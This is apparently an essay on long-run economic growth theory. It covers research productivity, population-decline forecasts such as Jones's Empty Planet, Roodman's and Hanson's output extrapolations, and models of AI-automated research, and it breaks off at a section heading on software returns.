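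In such an economy, a constant population can sustain steady growth indefinitely by devoting a constant share of its effort to research. A larger population invents more in total, but its living standards do not rise any faster.

Bloom and colleagues studied particular products mainly to test these models. Research on corn and on chips grew many times over, but neither improved any faster, contrary to what the models imply. The firms they studied also increased their research without growing faster. One could reply that "corn" is really many products, each for a different soil or pest, and that their number has also grown.

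A rough calculation makes that reply less convincing for the whole economy. The American population grew about 2.6-fold between 1930 and 2015. If the number of products grew in proportion, as Peretto argues from international evidence, research effort per product still rose about ninefold. Economic growth did not rise with it. The number of products would have had to grow far faster than the population to explain this.

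Bloom and colleagues also considered the reverse possibility, that every product soon reaches its limits and growth comes entirely from new ones, such as electric power after steam. Economy-wide research productivity would then be constant even if it fell for each product. The economy-wide figures rule this out because they include the effects of new products.

### More patents, slower growth

Most of this evidence relates research effort directly to growth, without measuring the ideas in between. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines the step from research to ideas and the step from ideas to growth. It uses patents to measure ideas and links them to census records of American private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021.

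In these data, the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did the numbers of frequently cited patents and "breakthrough" patents per dollar. A firm that spent 1 percent more on research obtained about 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly traded companies, which supplied much of the earlier evidence but now hold a smaller share of all patents.

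The second step did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and the link was strongest in the most recent years. The part of growth that patents do not explain declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas have not become harder to find and that other forces have slowed growth, particularly after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might have become harder to sell.

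This is strong evidence against a φ of −2.1. At that value, even improvements of a fixed size would take more and more research, so one would expect patents per dollar to fall. It is weaker evidence against semi-endogenous growth in general. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage increase in its stock of patents, and a larger stock needs more new patents each year to grow by the same percentage. If φ were 0.5, for example, patents per researcher would rise as knowledge accumulated, but a constant growth rate would still require more and more researchers.

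Patents are also only a rough measure of ideas. Many ideas are never patented, and those could be the ones that have become scarcer, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas than they used to. If so, part of the problem would be that ideas spread less, and Kremer takes their spread for granted in his theory.

If additional researchers find as many ideas as ever but regulation or weak competition keeps firms from using them, the slowdown is consistent with Kremer's claim that more people produce more ideas. Adding researchers would not remove the causes of the slowdown in that case, though better policy might.

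### Less able researchers

When the share of people in research rises, the new researchers may be less gifted than those already there. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by Fort and colleagues, show that average research productivity falls for this reason as more people choose research over other work. The fall ends when the share levels off.

A larger population does not lower the average ability of researchers, because it contains more people at every level of talent. If part of the measured fall in research productivity comes from less able recruits, the estimated β is too high for predicting the effect of population growth. If such recruits explained a third of the fall, the true β would be about 2, and population growth of 1 percent a year would sustain technological growth of 0.5 percent instead of 0.3. In Kremer's equation with a land share of one third, B would rise from −0.03 to about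 0.3, and the equation would again produce the long acceleration, but in a weaker form.

Bloom and colleagues believe that they have largely allowed for this, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. That holds only to the extent that pay reflects research talent. They also divide research spending by average graduate incomes, which may rise too slowly if the average graduate becomes less able as more people go to college. Research effort would then appear to grow too fast. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with output per person in place of graduate incomes and found similar results.

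They also assume that λ is 1, although researchers may duplicate each other's work. They argue that research productivity would still have fallen even if they halved the growth of research effort to allow for this. That is true, but the size of the fall matters for the questions above as well as its direction.

### Who counts as a researcher

Official statistics leave out much of the work that produces new ideas. In the United States most recorded research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of workers. Starting a new kind of business usually does not count as research, though Jones thinks it arguably should. It is also unclear how much of the research in Germany, Japan or China should be counted when explaining American growth.

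An undercount does not bias β if the missing share stays constant. But the statistics probably missed a larger share of research in the 1930s than they do now, because companies have since moved work that engineers once did on the factory floor into separate research departments. The true increase in effort was therefore probably less than 23-fold.

The measure of research output has similar problems. Economists usually estimate technology as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. This measure declined for two decades in Italy and Spain. As Jones remarks, people there surely did not forget how to do things. They must have used their workers and capital less well. Similar changes in the United States can hide or exaggerate the effect of new ideas on productivity.

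Research surveys would not count Julian Simon's taxi dispatcher or supermarket clerk. If people like them produce a large part of all improvements, total research effort has grown much more slowly than the official figures, because the number of such people rises only with the population. With a β of 3.1, research effort growing by 4.3 percent a year corresponds to technology growing by about 1.4 percent. With the same growth in technology, β would be about 1.5 if true effort grew half as fast, and about 0.7 if it grew by only 1 percent a year, like the population. The lower value is close to the one in Jones's simulation of the distant past.

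## Forecasts for a shrinking population

Once the share of people in research stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, and population growth is coming to an end. Economists have therefore started to work out what the theory implies for a shrinking world population.

### When world population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. It gives an 80 percent chance that the peak comes before the end of this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30 percent ten years earlier. The UN Population Division had published no newer edition by late October 2026.

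In 2024 women worldwide had 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the one before, is about 2.1 in countries where few children die. Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls to that level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum.

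Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier and lower peak. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, because of higher mortality in poor countries, and think fertility is already close to it. In 37 countries, recent births were 9.3 percent below the UN's projections. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report that fertility has a downward trend of its own in 219 of 236 countries and that none of these trends is levelling off. The UN, by contrast, assumes a slight rebound in many countries where women have fewer than two children.

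A third projection comes from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and runs to 2300. The table shows its central scenario. The 2100 figure follows from the percentages in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026).

| Projection | Peak | 2100 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | not given |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion, about 2056 | not given | not given |
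| IIASA, central scenario | about 2080 | 10 billion | 4.2 billion |

In the central scenario, population falls by about 0.4 percent a year between 2100 and 2300, assuming that women eventually have 1.75 children on average. IIASA's largest scenario has 1.6 times as many people as its smallest in 2100. By 2300 it has 16 times as many, and the totals range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Forecasts of technology after the population peak therefore depend on a guess about family size in the distant future.

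Population is already declining in much of the world that does research. It has peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Germany and Japan, and the UN expects them to lose 14 percent of their people over thirty years, or half a percent a year.

### Why knowledge reaches a ceiling

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, takes the standard growth models and makes one change, which is to let population fall at a constant rate η (eta). In the simplest case the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's simple model. If G is the growth rate today, the growth rate after t years is

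(dA/dt)/A = G × e^(−ηt)

Suppose G and η are both 1 percent. Technology grows by 1 percent in the first year, 0.99 percent in the second, 0.98 percent in the third, and so on. Because these rates shrink in a fixed proportion, they add up to a finite total, G/η, even over an infinite time. The logarithm of A can rise by that amount and no more, so

ceiling for A = A today × e^(G/η)

When G and η are equal, technology never exceeds 2.7 times today's level, which is what a hundred years of progress at the present pace would produce. If population stayed constant, the same equation would give growth of 1 percent a year forever.

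The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. With a crowding exponent of 1, it becomes

ceiling for A = A today × (1 + βG/η)^(1/β)

where β is the difficulty exponent. The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's technology when technology is now growing by 1 percent a year. Jones's model has no land or machines, so income per person rises by the same multiple.

| Yearly fall in population | Simplest case | β = 3 |
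|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Jones states that technology gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find, and in about 250 years in the simplest case. Those figures match a population falling by 0.5 percent a year. But he calculates the ceiling using a decline of 1 percent a year, and at that rate his formula gives 49 to 73 years if ideas get harder to find and 97 years in the simplest case.

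He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. It happens only if the population keeps shrinking. A small but constant population still finds some ideas every year, so living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

With β at 3, however, the end of growth in the number of researchers matters more than the decline that follows. After 200 years, technology would be 7.4 times as advanced as now if it kept improving at 1 percent a year, 1.9 times if the number of researchers stayed constant, and 1.5 times if that number fell by 1 percent a year. If the modern estimate of β is right, technological progress would slow severely even if birth rates recovered just enough to hold the population steady.

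### The way out, and how it can close

Jones also describes an outcome he calls the Expanding Cosmos, in which population and knowledge both keep growing. In this version of the model, parents choose how many children to have. They care about their descendants but ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best by their own standards. If a government corrects this, for example by subsidizing children, population can grow forever, and technology grows in proportion to it.

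The correction can come too late, because as population falls and knowledge accumulates, the ideas that one more child would add become negligible compared with the existing stock. With Jones's parameter values, the turning point comes when technology growth has slowed to 0.1 percent a year. After that, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. If technology growth starts at 1 percent a year and population falls by half a percent a year, growth takes roughly two centuries to slow to that rate in his model.

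This trap depends on how much people value descendants for their own sake. If people valued them enough, the population would never shrink. The Expanding Cosmos also looks better than it should, because a model without land can hold any number of people without making anyone worse off. The UN's figures give a more immediate reason not to delay. By the late 2030s, half of the women in countries whose population has already peaked will be too old to have children, so policies to raise birth rates will affect fewer people.

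Jones does not present the Empty Planet as a forecast. He lists things that could prevent it, including artificial intelligence that does research, an end to deaths from ageing, and the spread of groups that have many children.

### From a model to a forecast

In *After the Spike* (2025), Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue for stabilizing the world's population instead of letting it shrink. They start from three premises: birth rates will fall below two children per woman almost everywhere and stay there, people gain from living alongside many others because they share each other's discoveries, and additional good lives are valuable in themselves. Their argument about progress depends only on the claim that fewer people find fewer ideas, not on Jones's ceiling.

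Their first premise has considerable support. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* reports that two thirds of people live in countries where the birth rate is below two births per woman. It distinguishes births in a single year, which drop when women merely postpone having children, from the number of children a generation of women has over a lifetime, which determines the size of the next generation. If every two adults have 1.6 children, each generation is a fifth smaller than the last, and after ten generations about a tenth of the people are left. But reliable contraception and small families have existed together for only a few generations, a short record for predicting the next ten.

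The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to nearly stop for a long time, perhaps centuries. He assumes that innovation rises and falls with the size of the world economy, that the economy will shrink along with the population, and that mainstream culture will not return to larger families by itself. He expects the pause to end when small, inward-looking religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, have replaced most of the present population. A group of half a million that doubles every twenty years would take 280 years to reach 8 billion.

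Jones gives an example of fertility this high, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Hanson's forecast requires such groups to keep their customs and their members for about ten generations while they grow from a tiny minority into most of humanity. It also leaves open whether communities wary of modern life would take up research once they were large.

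### How long more researchers could make up for fewer people

A growing share of people in research can offset a shrinking population for a while. If population falls by 1 percent a year, the share has to rise by 1 percent a year to keep the number of researchers constant. With a β of 3, the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. The share then has to rise by 4 percent a year.

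| Total rise in the research share | Years of constant researcher numbers | Years of constant 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 69 | 17 |
| 5-fold | 161 | 40 |
| 10-fold | 230 | 58 |
| 20-fold | 300 | 75 |

A tenfold rise in the share of people who do research, from one in a hundred to one in ten, could hold off a decline in the number of researchers for more than two centuries but sustain present growth for less than sixty years.

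The fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe would be smaller if the new researchers came from groups that have had little chance to do research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing.

Round numbers can illustrate the size of this reserve. Suppose that three quarters of researchers are men. If as many women as men did research, the number of researchers would rise by half, enough to offset 41 years of a 1 percent annual decline. Suppose also that only 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people live in countries that make full use of their talent. If the other countries caught up, the number of researchers would quadruple, which would offset another 139 years of decline.

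These gains happen only once. In Jones's equation with a β of 3, quadrupling the number of researchers today and then letting that number fall by 1 percent a year raises the ceiling on technology from 1.6 to 2.4 times today's level. In the simplest case, the ceiling rises from 2.7 to 55 times today's level. How much untapped talent could help therefore depends mostly on β. If β is well below 3, as it would be if official statistics exaggerate the growth of research, untapped talent could support centuries of substantial progress.

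Longer or better education is a weaker reply, because each generation gains only a fixed amount of skill from its years of school. Smaller families may not even bring better schooling. MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found no evidence that lower birth rates led to more resources per pupil.

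### What fewer people gain

When a population shrinks, each person has more land. In Kremer's production equation with a land share of 0.1, a population decline of 1 percent a year raises income per person by 0.1 percent a year, or 22 percent over two centuries. With a land share of one third, income per person nearly doubles in that time. Strictly speaking, then, living standards do not stagnate once the model includes land.

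Jones doubts that gains from having more land per person can continue indefinitely. He asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with all the earth's land and resources would have an extremely high income. Kremer's equation implies that the answer is yes, because it lets land replace labour without limit. If land can replace labour only up to a point, the gains eventually stop.

A shrinking workforce would gain even less from machines. It would have more machines per worker only if machines wore out more slowly than the workforce shrank, but they wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent.

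A shrinking population seems to do little to limit warming, the environmental benefit people most expect from it. *Is Less Really More?* compares a shrinking world with one whose population stabilizes above its present level. The two differ by billions of people in 2200 but very little in temperature. The UN points out that fewer people need less food, housing and infrastructure, but adds that a sustainable future depends more on people's behavior than on their number.

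### Low birth rates since 1950

The same work by Acemoglu and his co-authors is the most direct challenge to these forecasts. They compared countries since 1950 and found that those with a birth rate lower by 1 per 100 people had about 22 percent more output per working-age adult 40 years later, and 29 percent more after 60 years. This gain offset the loss of workers, so total output did not fall. In the United States, areas with fewer births had faster wage growth and moved towards industries that do more research.

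Their explanation, which resembles Robert Allen's account of the spinning jenny, is that firms develop and adopt labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Areas with fewer births also had a larger share of patents in fields such as automation.

The four economists used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of age from the effect of population size. Countries with more military deaths, which were mostly of young men, later had higher output per person. Civilian deaths shrank the population without changing its ages much, and output per person was later lower in countries that had more of them. The civilian result fits the view that losing people is harmful in itself, although countries where many civilians died had usually also lost homes, factories and officials.

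Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues found similar evidence in Japan, where growth looks poor per person but surprisingly good per working-age adult. Much of an ageing country's apparent stagnation comes from its rising number of pensioners.

These findings are a serious problem for Hanson's premise that the economy shrinks along with the population. They also count against the idea that an older workforce must be slow to adopt new technology. They are much weaker evidence about Jones's ceiling, because a country with few births can use ideas from abroad. World population more than tripled between 1950 and 2025, so even the countries with the fewest children could draw on a growing number of foreign inventors. Comparing countries therefore cannot show what happens when the number of inventors worldwide falls.

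## Extending the long-run trend into the future

In forecasts based on a shrinking population, progress slows. Researchers who instead extrapolate the long acceleration of world output get explosive growth within decades. The most careful extrapolation is a 2020 study by Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity for innovation than population is. His equation also assumes that people reinvest part of what they have in the sources of further growth, an assumption that fits output better than population.

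His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total. Output reaches $274 billion in 1500 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Income per person hardly changes before 1500, so the early part of the series mostly repeats the disputed population figures discussed earlier.

In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

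where Y is output, B is the scale exponent, s measures how strongly reinvestment raises growth, and δ (delta) is the rate at which productive capacity decays. Kremer's regressions add one error to each period, but Roodman lets shocks occur at every instant. A plague that reduces output then also reduces later growth, because growth depends on output. In Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the study, one of twenty simulated histories explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000.

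The data since 10,000 BC give a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the simulated paths become infinite by 2047, and the 95 percent confidence range for that date is 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

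The date depends on which data he uses.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World population from 10,000 BC | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person from 10,000 BC | 1.70 | 2028 |

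Population has almost the same B as output but is projected to explode more than a century later, probably because of the recent fall in birth rates. The equation describes output per person badly. When Roodman starts the output-per-person version in 10,000 BC, the median path explodes before 6600 BC.

Errors in the ancient figures have a fairly small effect on the projected date. Roodman divided the earliest figures by 2.7 and made smaller reductions to later ones, which moved the median date only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. This check covers errors that all go in one direction, but not the possibility that growth came in separate jumps.

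### Where the equation misses

Roodman tested whether the industrial revolution broke with the earlier trend by fitting the equation to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even when he fitted the equation to all the earlier data. Since 1990, output has been unexpectedly low.

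The next table shows the growth rates that his final estimates give for output at the start of each period, leaving out random shocks.

| Period | Yearly growth by the equation | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

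Growth was below the curve in the first millennium, above it from 1820 to the 1960s, and below it again recently. Roodman's statistical test confirms that neighbouring errors are related, which is the kind of evidence he said should count against a curve. A smooth line through the whole record is therefore a good summary of how much growth has sped up, but a poor guide to any particular half-century.

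### Why the model explodes, and how it could collapse

Roodman argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input that can grow increases by an amount equal to current output. Doubling all the inputs except technology doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

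| Generation | Output if technology is fixed | Output if technology also grows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation. When output can also improve technology, it grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Standard growth models avoid such explosions because economists make technology and labour grow at fixed rates that output cannot affect. Roodman concludes that these models yield steady growth only because economists assume it. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) partly answers this with a model in which measured output keeps growing under less restrictive conditions than usual.

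Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because new methods take time to spread, people change their behaviour as circumstances change, and all production needs energy. He also ran a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources that renew slowly. Output accelerates as before until the resources run out, then falls almost to zero.

Roodman therefore interprets the infinity as a sign of instability. If the old pattern continues, he thinks another economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI, but environmental damage or a technological disaster could cause a collapse instead. The simulation with resources supports the claim that a model with accelerating growth can end either way. It gives little evidence about which is more likely, because he chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration.

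Earlier authors, several of them physicists, had fitted related curves to population or output. They include Sergei Kapitza, Andrey Korotayev, and Anders Johansen with Didier Sornette. Roodman complains that such studies do not describe their methods precisely or give standard errors. Much like Roodman, Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a sign that growth is about to change character. They and Kapitza also adjusted their equations for the recent slowdown in population growth. Models that fit a hyperbola to the past can therefore give very different forecasts, depending on how the modeller adjusts the end of the curve.

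### A history in steps

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) instead divides two million years of economic history into three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant doubling time. It adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier point of comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
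|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

In Hanson's preferred version, industry takes over from farming very gradually, so growth today is a mixture of the two modes and should still be speeding up. This is why the doubling time for industry is much shorter than any the world economy has had.

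If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The start date is harder to estimate. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as either of the two modes before it, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would end after forty years. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next mode's start.

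A history of growth in steps can lead to an even more extreme forecast than a smooth acceleration. Hanson suggests that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy passes a certain size or level of technology. The next step could then come without warning during a period of steady growth. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses this point to argue that growth could still speed up dramatically this century even if history turned out to consist of separate modes. He concedes that his case would then be somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern.

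Hanson's estimate of the speed rests on three ratios, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. He also tested his method using only data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The results are respectable, but Hanson already knew how the century had gone when he chose which kinds of curve to try.

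Other accounts in which growth changes in steps lead to much more moderate forecasts. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls until that amount jumps. He dates such jumps to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, he suggests that the chance of a jump is roughly 0.5 to 1 percent each year. The probability of another one within fifty years would then be 22 to 39 percent. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better than the exponential one. Growth in steps therefore does not by itself imply a growth explosion. The forecast depends on how large and how frequent the steps are, and three or four steps are too few to estimate either reliably.

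### Did the singularity end with the baby boom?

In 2019 the essayist Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Paul Christiano, argued that the singularity had been "cancelled" around 1960. For thousands of years the world economy had taken less and less time to double, and extending that trend would have brought the doubling time to zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped getting shorter.

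Alexander argues that the loop between people and ideas broke when richer families stopped having more children. Wealth then went into machines such as tractors, which can do farm work but cannot invent anything. Societies could still turn money into research by sending a larger share of their people to college, but less effectively. An AI system that could do the work of a researcher would restore the loop. Money could buy more of these systems, their ideas would produce more money, and growth could accelerate again.

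His graph measured time in years before 2020, a date he chose for convenience, and a later date would have made the break look less sharp. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* avoids this problem by comparing doubling times with the size of the world economy. It also finds that acceleration slowed in the twentieth century and reversed in the century's last decades. The slowdown is real, but AI Impacts considers it unclear whether the earlier acceleration came from a larger economy or a larger population. The fall in birth rates can explain why the acceleration ended only if the acceleration came from a larger population.

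The most advanced economies fit the population explanation less well. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, while world population has risen about sevenfold. If the rate of progress rose in proportion to population, American growth should have sped up greatly well before 1960. World output accelerated between 1820 and 1960 partly because more countries industrialized and partly because population grew faster, neither of which requires faster invention in the most advanced economies.

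Jones's theory that ideas get harder to find can reconcile these facts. Under this theory, more people still produce more ideas, but buying more researchers would speed up progress only if their number grew fast enough. This makes Alexander's conclusion less certain.

His argument also undermines using the old curve to predict a date. Before 1800, the loop's speed depended on how much food a family needed and how many of its children survived. For AI researchers, it would depend on the cost of chips and electricity and on how much useful research a machine can do. The population record doesn't measure these things. If AI restored the link between wealth and research, growth could be much faster or slower than the old trend. The case for acceleration would then rest on the theory of the loop and on evidence about AI, and history would show only that such a loop may have operated before.

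### World output up to 2026

Several years of new data now allow a first test of the fitted models. World output in 2026 should be about 23 percent above its 2019 level, based on the growth rates in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) and the fund's latest forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table compares this increase with what the models imply.

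| | World output in 2026 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2.5% a year | +19% |
| Actual | +23% |
| Hanson's preferred curve | +48% |
| Roodman's model, median path | +67% |

The pandemic explains only a small part of the gap. If output had grown by 3 percent in 2020 instead of shrinking, and had still rebounded in 2021, the total increase would be about 30 percent.

On Roodman's estimates, output in 2026 is at roughly the 16th percentile, meaning that about one in six of the model's paths would be as low or lower. The recent figures would count much more heavily against the model if it did not allow for implausibly large shocks. At the present size of the economy, its typical random shock is about 10 percent of output a year, while actual world growth since 1950 has stayed between about −3 and 7 percent. Roodman acknowledges that his equation ties the size of the shocks to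 the rate of growth for mathematical convenience, and that this may misstate them. Even with the present shocks, growth of 3 percent a year until 2040 would leave output among the lowest 5 percent of paths.

The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. Starting from output in 2026 with the same estimates gives about 2051. With an older set of output figures by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, he got 2022. The best hyperbola in Hanson's paper became infinite in 2004.

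### How much weight the trend deserves

Physical limits rule out infinite output but not a period of very fast growth. Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times output in 2019, with growth of around 18 percent a year. To rule that out, one would have to show that energy or materials would run short before output grew sevenfold, not just that the earth is finite.

Roodman presents his model as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often something has happened before. He contrasts it with the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, and wants to use each to correct the other. This is reasonable if the past cases resemble the present one. But the long record contains only one world economy, and the change in birth rates is a specific reason to think that the economy no longer works as it did.

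Someone might still give the model a small weight, such as 5 percent, which would affect some forecasts more than others. The most likely growth rate for the 2040s would hardly change. Expected output would become meaningless, because 5 percent of infinity is infinite. The probability of explosive growth this century would rise by up to 5 percentage points, which could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare.

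That weight should also change with new data. Growth since 2019 was about seven times as probable under a steady forecast of 2.5 percent a year, with typical yearly errors of 2 percentage points, as under Roodman's model. Someone who gave Roodman's model a 20 percent chance in 2019 and the steady forecast 80 percent should now give Roodman's model about 3 percent. This lowers the chance of an explosion on the old schedule, but it barely affects the chance that AI will start a new acceleration, since most of the seven years since 2019 passed before AI systems could do much research.

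## Growth models in which AI does the research

If machines can do research, a society can use its output to build more researchers without waiting for births. As Alexander argued in 2019, this would restore Kremer's loop, with new machines taking the place of new people.

The mathematician I. J. Good described a similar loop in 1965. He wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find or one part of the work may hold back the rest.

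### Machines that can make more machines

Suppose that machines can do every task, and that land does not matter. With K for the number of machines and A for what each produces in a year, output is

Y = A × K

If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share d of the old ones wears out each year, then

growth rate of machines = s × A − d

This economy grows even if nobody invents anything, because machines build machines. Any improvement in A raises its growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy a single invention raises output once and growth then returns to its old rate. The table uses investment of 20 percent and wear of 5 percent, the values Jones and Tonetti (2026) chose for their simulations in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

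| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% |
| $0.80 | 11% |
| $1.60 | 27% |

When land is added back to the model, output is A × K^α × T^(1 − α), which is Kremer's production equation with machines instead of people. "Land" here means everything that people cannot multiply, including minerals and sites for power stations. If a constant share of output goes to research, growth accelerates under the same condition as before, which is that β is less than 1 divided by the land share. The economy-wide estimate of β is about 3, so growth accelerates if the land share is 0.1 and may or may not accelerate if it is one third.

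Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that automating all production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, since labour would receive a shrinking share of fast-growing output.

### Better software on the same hardware

Factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can start using a better AI program almost immediately. Much of the recent literature is therefore about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without new hardware.

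Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of hardware can do, and let C be the amount of hardware. If AI does all the research, research effort is C × A. Putting this into the research equation gives

(dA/dt)/A = g × C^λ × A^(λ(1 − β))

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A only if β is below 1. Most writers on AI use the inverse, 1/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so the condition becomes 1/β > 1.

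The condition is much stricter than Kremer's. In his farming economy with a land share of one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. A 1 percent improvement in software supports only 1 percent more AI researchers, so the feedback loop works as if the land share were 1.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold, assuming that λ is 1 and that software efficiency doubles in the first year after AI takes over all the research.

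| Doubling of software efficiency | 1/β = 1.5 | 1/β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 30 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.4 years | 35 years |

In the first case, the doubling times add up to just under five years, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. In the second case, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

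In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord derives a similar equation and observes that it describes growth in the quantity of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But nobody has a good equation for that, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

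### A jump in the number of researchers

AI could speed up progress for decades even if the feedback loop did not sustain itself, because research effort would jump when AI systems began doing research. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one such company's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

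Suppose that total research effort across the economy rises a hundredfold and then stays constant, that β is 3, and that technology was growing by 1 percent a year. If λ is 1, technology doubles in a little over two years, compared with 70 years at the old pace. Its growth rate falls back to 1 percent after 33 years, when technology is 4.6 times as advanced as before the jump. If λ is 0.5, doubling takes 12 years.

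Moving people into research cannot produce a jump this big. Such a jump would have a large effect even if ideas get harder to find as fast as the pessimistic view holds.

### Estimates of β for software

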